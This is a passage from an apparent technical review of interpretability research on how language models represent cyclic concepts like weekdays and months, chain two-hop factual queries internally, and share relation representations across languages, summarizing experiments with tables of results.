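The penalty λ discourages the autoencoder from describing a circle with two dictionary vectors, because points on the circle would usually need both at once. The autoencoder instead tends to learn many vectors that point to different parts of the circle, with neighbouring vectors similar to each other. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In the smallest GPT-2, the plots showed loops for days, months and years of the 20th century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they showed loops for days and months, with "winter" between December and January.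 The researchers inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral and found no other clear cases. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two simpler features. A split is possible if the two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if they are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. Weekdays arranged on a unit circle fit neither case. Their coordinates x and y depend on each other, since y must be 0 when x is 1, and both are nonzero for most days.

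Real data rarely fit this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measured how closely each group fit it. The three GPT-2 loops ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups. But under a strict reading of the definition, seven isolated points are reducible, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. So it matters whether hidden states also fill the space between the days.

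### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing among the days or months would give 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

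For the other two models, the researchers trained a linear readout from the state at the day's token to the day's position on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved that position to Thursday's and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts, so the later layers could get the day named in the question only from the circle. In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying in the whole state from a prompt about Thursday, especially for weekdays.

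They measured success by the old answer's score minus the new answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, this difference averaged −2.58 for the trained readout and −2.01 for the plane found with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's plane also worked when they moved it from layer 8 to layer 6 (−2.32), but the trained readout didn't (0.03). This suggests that the autoencoder's plane is closer to what the model uses. In both models, the edits stopped working after about layer 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token.

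The circle therefore carries the day named in the question. These edits don't show that the model finds the answer by turning the circle.

### When the step size varies

For a fixed step, such as "two days after", one rotation is enough. A model that answers all 49 questions has to combine a day with a step size, and adding two angles requires products:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

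An affine map of the day alone can't find the weekday a given number of steps later, because it doesn't receive the step size. An affine map of both inputs can't either, because it only adds a term for the day to a term for the step, so each answer's score after the unembedding has the form F(day) + G(step).

Scores of this form cannot give the right answer to all 49 questions. Seven questions have the answer "Wednesday" and seven have the answer "Friday", and each set contains every day and every step size exactly once. The total score for "Wednesday" is therefore the same over both sets, and so is the total for "Friday". But getting the first set right requires the total for "Wednesday" to be higher than the total for "Friday", and getting the second set right requires the reverse.

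Ordinary addition raises the same problem if a model represents numbers as angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the state for a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

state = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

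The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, for example, and the one with T = 2 encodes whether the number is even. In GPT-J, replacing the state for a in the wrong sum with the fitted helix for the right number raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21. Substituting the real state raised it by 8.34, and substituting the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so the states probably contain other structure too.

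According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, feedforward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers read out the answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identity above, but they couldn't isolate that step.

### Six months after August

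Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding ordinary numbers, instead of using circles of period 7 or 12. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

Researchers identified the part of the last token's state that holds the result and swapped it between prompts. Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the opposite direction, inserting the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt gave 14 or, oddly, 114. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. When it got a months question wrong, the swap often produced the right sum, so in those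 cases the error came from converting the sum to a month.

The answer appears at the last token after layer 18, but a circular representation of days or months is not reliably present there until layers 22 to 25. The model therefore can't have computed the answer by rotating that representation.

The addition still uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. In layer 18, 28 feedforward neurons do most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other feedforward neurons in that layer reduced it to 86%. Each feedforward neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the state. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one reading and the step from the other, which gives the kind of product that adding angles requires. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how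 the model converts a sum such as 14 into February.

### Why training produces circles

If the model doesn't compute with the month circle, something else must explain why the circle exists. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur together. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. Methods like word2vec learn from the score

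M = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

which is high when words i and j occur together more often than chance predicts. The learned vectors come from the patterns that the matrix M amplifies most (its leading eigenvectors).

Suppose, for example, that each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the opposite season. With the seasons in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix M of these scores multiplies the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 4, but that pattern doesn't distinguish the seasons. M multiplies (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) by 2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0. Using the two patterns multiplied by 2 as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which lie on a circle. For twelve months, the same calculation gives sine and cosine waves.

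The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. Other words also provide information about the season, since "ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August". Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, and their vectors form an open curve, as the theory predicts. The proofs apply only to word vectors, but the predicted shapes match those in large language models.

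Two other papers support the idea that the statistics determine the shape. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained loops by training small networks to compress lists of which words appear in pieces of internet text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere for objects in the night sky. A circle of months is therefore not evidence that a model has a matrix for "the next month".

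### The space between two days

Researchers disagree about whether points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that the state for Tuesday moves towards Monday when it follows "very early on" and towards Wednesday when it follows "very late on". They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another along the loop and along a straight line. Along the loop, probability moved smoothly through the days in between, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the outputs were about 2.7 times as far from the model's normal ones (0.93 against 0.34). The choice of path matters only for partial steps, since both paths end at the same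 state.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the days behave like seven separate states. The smooth transitions came from steering at layer 28, close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted a day's state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

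Their evidence on time of day is strong, but the evidence from steering at layer 2 is weaker because part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names. The dispute matters little for relation maps, because a map for "the next day" only has to be right for the seven weekdays.

### Detecting a cycle before fitting a map

1. **Follow the facts.** Use each object as the next subject. If the chain returns to its start, no translation can work unless subjects and answers have different vectors. A chain of length two means the relation is symmetric. Don't use the average offset as evidence of a circle, because with shared vectors it is zero for any arrangement of the states once the list covers the whole cycle.

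2. **Average the states.** Put every item into the same set of sentences (Gupta and colleagues used 20) and average its states at each layer. The surrounding text shifts all seven days together. In web text, the states for one day were spread over 0.65 of the circle's radius. The spread fell to 0.23 after the researchers put all seven days into each text and subtracted their average.

3. **Check the order.** Find the shortest closed route through the averages. Seven days allow 360 different routes, so calendar order is unlikely to come up by chance. An open curve can also pass this test, so compare the gap from Sunday to Monday with the other six.

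4. **Compare rival shapes.** Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, look for a linear projection in which distances between states match those of a chosen shape. For two dates a fraction δ of a year apart, the distance is δ on a line and 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle. The shape with the smallest error on held-out data wins, and shuffled labels serve as a control. Calendar dates formed a loop in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but rival shapes often scored almost as well. At the end of prompts that asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters. The test should therefore use the token and layer from which the map will read.

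5. **Fit the map in the plane of the circle.** An affine map in two dimensions has six unknowns, so three days and their successors determine it. Test it on the other four, including the step from Sunday to Monday. In the full space, a perfect fit to all seven days means nothing, because some matrix will fit even a random assignment of days to days.

6. **Estimate a separate map for each step size.** If the step varies from prompt to prompt and a single decoder has to handle all of them, it needs to be nonlinear and to read both the starting point and the step.

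## Testing whether a model chains two relations internally

A person completing "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" might first work out that the tower is in France and then recall France's capital. Researchers call such a prompt a two-hop query, and they call France, the unstated intermediate answer, the bridge entity. A language model that answers without writing out any steps might identify France internally first, or it might have learned a direct link from the tower to Paris.

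### What chaining two maps requires

Suppose W₁ and b₁ map a landmark's state s to its country, and W₂ and b₂ map a country's state to its capital. Applying one map after the other gives

capital = W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Composing two affine maps gives a single affine map with the matrix W₂W₁. An affine map that works from landmarks to capitals is therefore no evidence that the model goes through the country. If both maps are translations, the composed map adds b₁ + b₂. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) studies the translation case in a small model that isn't a language model. The model has to learn from examples that one relation's vector is the sum of two others.

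The formula works only if the output of the first map is a valid input for the second, and for the maps estimated in GPT-J it isn't. The landmark map takes a state after layer 6 and produces a state for the end of the network, after layer 28. The capital map takes the state at the last token of a country's name after layer 3. The two states may encode "France" in different coordinates. In addition, the final state only has to make "France" the next word, while the input to W₂ has to contain facts about France, including its capital. The results of Rohweder and colleagues also suggest that linear decoding depends largely on what the subject's state already contains.

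The network normally runs its layers once, in order, so a bridge entity such as France has to appear early enough, and in a form that later layers can use to look up a capital. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) addresses the form by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. These examples align the entity's representation as the answer to one question with its representation as the subject of the next.

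Errors can also help test whether a model chains the two relations. A model that chains them and wrongly places a tower in Italy should name Rome as the capital of the tower's country, whereas a model that links the tower directly to a capital could still answer correctly.

### Finding the bridge entity

The logit lens can show whether "France" appears inside the network while the model processes the question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used it on 45,595 two-hop prompts in three LLaMA-2 models. For a prompt asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", they applied the lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of the singer's name, Stevie Wonder.

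A high reading for Stevie Wonder is weak evidence by itself, because some names get high readings on many prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore compared it with the reading for a similar prompt that doesn't point to him. They changed the song to "Thriller" to test whether the song matters, and changed "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of" to test whether the relation matters, since the lens might show Stevie Wonder whenever the song title appears. If the change had no effect, the original prompt would give the higher reading about half the time by chance.

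| Change to the prompt | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |

These figures are for the best layer of each model, so they are slightly too high. They still show that the bridge entity often appears, and more often in the largest model.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a more flexible readout called Patchscopes. They inserted a hidden state into a new prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and checked whether the model then named the bridge entity. At the last token of the first subject, this worked for 41–78% of queries, depending on the model and on whether it answered the query correctly. The bridge entity usually appeared in early layers, where the logit lens often misses it. Because the method generates three texts per query for every pair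 of layers, running the same test on an unrelated entity would make these rates easier to interpret.

### Changing the bridge entity

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that later layers often don't use a bridge entity, such as France, even when the model has retrieved it correctly. The next test is therefore to change the bridge entity's representation and see whether the answer changes.

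Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state very slightly in the direction that most increases the lens reading for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the predictions moved closer for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, compared with 50% by chance. This test therefore gives weaker evidence for the second hop than for the first, and the evidence doesn't get stronger as models get larger.

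Both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts in the 7B model, which Yang and colleagues compare with a chance rate of 25%. But two unrelated tests that succeed 71% and 64% of the time would both succeed on about 45% of prompts, so the 46% figure adds almost no evidence that the two hops are connected. Results also varied widely by question type. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts when the first test changed the subject.

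Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, copied a state from a prompt that asks for the German translation of one word's opposite into a prompt that asks for the Spanish translation of another word's opposite. If the state carries only the first word's opposite (the bridge word), the model should translate that opposite into Spanish. The score for this answer rose by 0.20, but the score for the German translation of the same word also rose, by 0.24, so the state carried more than the bridge word. The score for the second prompt's original answer fell by 0.95, so the patch was much better at removing the old answer than at producing a new one.

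*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. It traces how features inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another when the model completes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" and for "say a capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes at once. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the intermediate step was mostly missing for cities outside the US, so one example doesn't establish how common the two-step route is.

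*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies internal reasoning more broadly. Suppressing the representations that the Jacobian lens picks out made the model worse at complex internal reasoning, though it could still write fluently. This suggests that such reasoning passes through intermediate concepts that the model could also put into words.

### When the first hop finishes too late

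Biran and colleagues asked why a model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. They suggest that a representation of France may form only after the layers that retrieve its capital have already run. To test this, they took queries that a model got wrong although it answered both separate questions correctly. They copied a hidden state from a late layer into the same position at an earlier layer and let the network continue. This method, back-patching, gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used.

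The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each entity, and the share of wrong answers that back-patching at the last token could correct.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, query answered correctly | Bridge entity, query answered wrongly | Final answer, query answered correctly | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
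| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

On average, the bridge entity appears before the final answer. The evidence is mixed on whether failures come from a late first hop. The bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four models, by as little as 0.2 layers, and slightly earlier in the other two.

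Back-patching provides better evidence, but its success rates are upper limits because an answer counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs. Some corrections could be lucky, and back-patching a state from an unrelated question would show how many. But chance alone wouldn't explain why most successes at the last token come from moving a state from an upper layer to a low one, as the hypothesis predicts. Biran and colleagues point out that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to improve answers, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers to use.

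The order of the hops is also disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve them in layer order at all.

### A direct route from subject to final answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared the two routes on 18 tasks, such as naming the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt gave ten examples showing only the first item and the final answer, so nothing in the prompt named the intermediate step.

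Models often failed at the combined task even when they could do each step separately. The share of such failures, called the compositionality gap, fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter version, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap was smaller for models that write out their reasoning before answering: 18% for o4-mini versus 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 versus 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

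To see how models reach correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B and looked for the intermediate answer. When the task was to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared clearly before the translation, but in the film task the director never appeared. For 82% of individual questions, the intermediate answer was either nearly absent or near the top of the lens's ranking. Its presence was only weakly related to accuracy.

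They then tested whether the direct route depends on geometry. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit one translation from the input embedding of the first item to the unembedding vector of the final answer's first token, and measured its fit on the rest. Across tasks, the better the translation fitted, the less the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). The relationship was weaker for a linear map, with an average r² of 0.53 across five models. This is surprising because an affine map often beats a translation for single relations, but both fits here go straight from input embeddings to unembedding vectors.

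The result suggests that a model takes a direct route when it has already learned the combined relation as one simple step. But differences in how many distinct answers each task has could produce the same pattern. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so birth years from 1940 to 1949 all start with the token "194". A translation that ignores the film and points towards a typical year would then fit well. The logit lens checks only the first token of a name, which would also make directors' names harder to detect than single-word opposites. When Patchscopes replaced the logit lens, r² fell to 0.30. Measuring how well a constant answer fits each task would help separate these explanations.

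### Filtering out questions that a model can guess

The Eiffel Tower is a poor test case because it stands in Paris. A model that associates the tower with Paris can name the capital of the tower's country without first identifying that country as France. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore leave out landmarks and parks in their country's capital.

Biran and colleagues filter more generally by deleting parts of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also test "The spouse of the performer" and "The spouse of Imagine". If the model answers "Yoko Ono" to either, they drop the query, because the model didn't need the full chain to answer. This removed about 8,000 to 12,000 of their 82,020 queries, depending on the model.

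A model could still have memorized the answer to the full question. In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out queries whose first subject and final answer might have appeared together in the training data. On the remaining queries, the best models combined known facts in 80% of cases where the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% where it was a year. One possible reason is that a model's state for France contains many facts about the country, while its state for 1984 contains few about the year.

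Testing with invented facts is the strictest way to rule out memorized answers, because no text can have linked the first subject to the final answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could combine two new facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer directly. They could answer directly when one fact was new and the other came from ordinary training.

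The failure may therefore come from how fine-tuning stores a fact rather than from a general inability to chain. Ordinary training repeats a fact in many contexts, which might make it available in later layers too, where the model can apply it to a bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial setups can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Newer models without written reasoning

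Current models chain facts much better than those in most of these experiments. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered about 10% of two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The questions were designed so that guessing would rarely work, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of an element. Gemini's prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, and its score was 46% without it. The extra tokens may give the model more positions in which to look up and combine facts.

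*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human roughly 15 to 40 minutes. It also reports much higher scores for Astra on tasks that require several lookups in a row. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. A loop would send late states back through earlier layers, as back-patching does, which may explain part of the gain.

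Smaller models trained from scratch still struggle to chain two relations, even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data required grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers required grows linearly.

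### Composing estimated maps

Nobody appears to have published a test of the composition W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ with two relation maps estimated from a language model. Adding function vectors can combine tasks, but it doesn't pass the output of one relation's map to another relation's map.

The closest experiment is by Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*. They used 6,547 questions about the birthplaces of celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. At each layer, they fitted a matrix to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers from the logit lens scores of 117 countries. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the matrix explained more than half of the variation in those final scores on held-out questions. For the first digit of the calling code in Llama-2-13B, it explained 86%.

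The matrix works on the scores of all the countries at once, so it can represent a model that gives some weight to both France and Belgium, and to the answers for both. Shalev and colleagues also applied it to questions about invented people, to check that it doesn't depend on facts about real celebrities. But the matrix has separate weights for each country, so it can't handle a country missing from its training data, whereas a true relation map should. Shalev and colleagues did not test whether changing the country scores changes the answer.

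A direct test could proceed as follows.

1. Estimate a map from landmarks to countries whose output is the state of the country's name in ordinary text, at the layer where the capital map reads. This puts the output in the form that the second map needs.
2. Apply the capital map to the result, using landmarks outside their country's capital, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and countries that neither map was estimated from.
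3. Compare the score with three others: the capital map applied to the real state for "Italy", a map estimated directly from landmarks to capitals, and a constant answer. In OLMo 3 7B, the separate maps match the model for 80% of landmarks and 88% of capitals, so if their errors are independent, the composed map should be right about 70% of the time.
4. Use the inverted landmark map to move the Tower of Pisa to Japan, and ask the model for the capital of the country where it stands. A model that chains should answer "Tokyo". If it still answers "Rome" although it now places the tower in Japan, it is using a direct link.

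## Testing whether languages share relation representations

A multilingual model can complete both "The capital of Poland is" and "La capitale de la Pologne est". It may use one "capital of" operation for both prompts, or it may have learned one for English and another for French. Written as affine maps, the two cases are

English: state for "Warsaw" = W s(Poland) + b

French: state for "Varsovie" = W′ s(Pologne) + b′

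The languages share a representation of the subject if "Poland" and "Pologne" have nearly the same state, and one of the relation if W and W′ have the same effect. The answers are different words in the two languages, so some step must select the output language. The constant term could do this, or the layers just before the output could.

### Decoding a non-English prompt

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to non-English prompts in the three sizes of Llama-2, whose training text is about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then "fleur", and the model had to continue with 花 ("flower"). The other two tasks were repeating a word and filling in a missing one. The 139 Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the lens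 directly gave the probabilities of the Chinese and English words.

In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese version of the word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and climbed steeply in the last five layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the two probabilities rose together. For French, German and Russian, the English word's probability rose first even in the repetition task, perhaps because the tokenizer splits many words in those languages into pieces. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were single tokens.

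English words therefore appear in the middle layers even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. This doesn't prove that the model translates the prompt into English and works from the translation, because the lens has to display every state as a word. Suppose a state has three coordinates. The first encodes the meaning "flower", the second encodes the language (positive for Chinese, negative for English), and the third holds information that the unembedding ignores, such as which language to answer in.

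| | State | Score for "flower", with vector (2, −1, 0) | Score for 花, with vector (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (1, 0, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| Last layer | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The middle state favours neither language, but the lens shows "flower" because the English word's vector has the larger component along the shared meaning. Wendler and colleagues suggest that real models have this bias because English words appear much more often in their training data. They also measured how much of each state lies in directions the unembedding uses. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this was about 20% of the value for a typical word's vector until layer 70 of 80, and rose to 30% after that. The lens therefore doesn't show most of what the middle layers encode.

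### Moving a concept between languages

Patching doesn't depend on the unembedding's bias in the middle layers, because the model itself turns the patched state into an answer. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

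| Layer of the copied state | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language is therefore present at the last token several layers before the concept, and the two can change separately. The researchers then copied the states at the word to be translated instead, from a chosen layer through all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered "book" in Chinese, so the copied states carried over the concept from the Italian prompt but not that prompt's output language.

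This could still work if the model stored a separate "book" for each language and could translate from any of them. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from five prompts, each with a different pair of languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

average state = concept + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives. If the two are entangled, the average should be a muddle. The probability of the right Chinese word stayed high and even rose, and the same happened in five other models. Averaging several prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help.

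The evidence for a gain is weaker because the five input languages included Chinese, so one of the averaged states came from the word the model had to produce. Leaving Chinese out would show whether copying explains part of the gain. The test also used simple concepts, and none that lack a counterpart in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

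### Moving a relation between languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues used the same method on factual prompts in English and ten other languages. They tested XGLM and EuroLLM, which are built like GPT, and mT5, which processes the prompt with one network and generates the answer with another. They always copied the state of the last token in an English prompt.

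| English prompt that supplies the state | Prompt that receives it | Answer | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (the official language of France is) | París | The relation, but not yet the language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, not Berlín | The relation and the output language |

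In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation arrives at the last token first, then the output language, then the object. Copying an English "capital of" signal into a Spanish prompt can therefore retrieve the capital, and the model still answers in Spanish if the signal comes from an early enough layer. For some languages, the English signal made the right answer more likely than the prompt's own signal did. This is good evidence that the languages share both the subject states and the way the model reads a relation from them. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time, so the experiment couldn't separate them.

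Dumas and colleagues found that the output language arrives early, while Fierro and colleagues found that it arrives after the relation. These results are compatible, because in a prompt that asks for a word in Italian, the output language is part of the task. In both studies, the last token's state encodes the task before it contains the answer.

The state always came from English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Turkish "capital of" state would work in a Korean prompt. The researchers also used only facts that the model recalled correctly in the languages concerned.

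Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then changed the relation, the subject and the output language one at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" ones gave the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features worked only at about four times their normal strength, but this threshold was similar in all three languages. The circuits were not identical. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three diagrams of the computation.

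Other work looked for components that a relation depends on across languages. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 3,000 neurons for each relation from English prompts alone. Switching off a relation's neurons lowered the model's accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested whether languages share representations of grammar, which matters for relations such as "plural of". They trained linear classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages, and used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that influenced each classifier most. Up to half of these features were the same from one language to another. Removing the features that at least two languages shared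 cut the classifiers' accuracy in Llama 3 8B to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter cut it to 64%.

The autoencoders learned mostly from English text, so they may lack features that only other languages use, which would make sharing look more common than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders reconstructed states from other languages well. They also steered the model with single features while it translated sentences, and could often change a verb's tense or a noun's number without affecting other properties. Some of these edits failed or produced nonsense, and they had to find the right steering strength separately for each language.

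### English or a language-neutral space

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared space is essentially English. They had four models write sentences and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared before the word itself. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. In the Llama and Aya models, nouns and verbs showed this pattern much more often than words like "the" and "of". These figures have the same weakness as the earlier lens results, since a language-neutral state could also decode to English.

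In a steering experiment, Schut and colleagues added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to make a model write about it in a language other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues reason that if the model's space were language-neutral, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

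That holds only if the vectors are equally accurate. A model that has read far more English may represent the topic more cleanly in English sentences, so the English vector could be a better estimate of a neutral direction. The improvement from averaging over languages is consistent with noise in the individual vectors. One test would be to average the topic vectors from several languages other than English. If the average matched the English vector, English would have no special role in steering.

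Lindsey and colleagues take a position between the two readings, arguing that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a shared representation that isn't English but has English as its default output. The features active on a paragraph and on its French or Chinese translation overlapped most in the middle layers and least in the first and last layers. But the shared "say large" feature connected more strongly to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional features for the output language.

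*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports this view. It compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found that a shared space formed in the middle layers however much of the training text was English. The evidence suggests that the languages share this space and that it lies closer to English in models trained mostly on English.

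### Reusing a vector or map in another language

If languages share a relation, a function vector extracted in one should work in another. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested this with translation in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They extracted separate vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, added each to prompts without examples, and tracked the rank of the correct word in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The rank improved in all ten. For "password", the words that gained most in Gemma-2-2B included the Italian "parola", the Spanish "contraseña" and the Russian "пароль".

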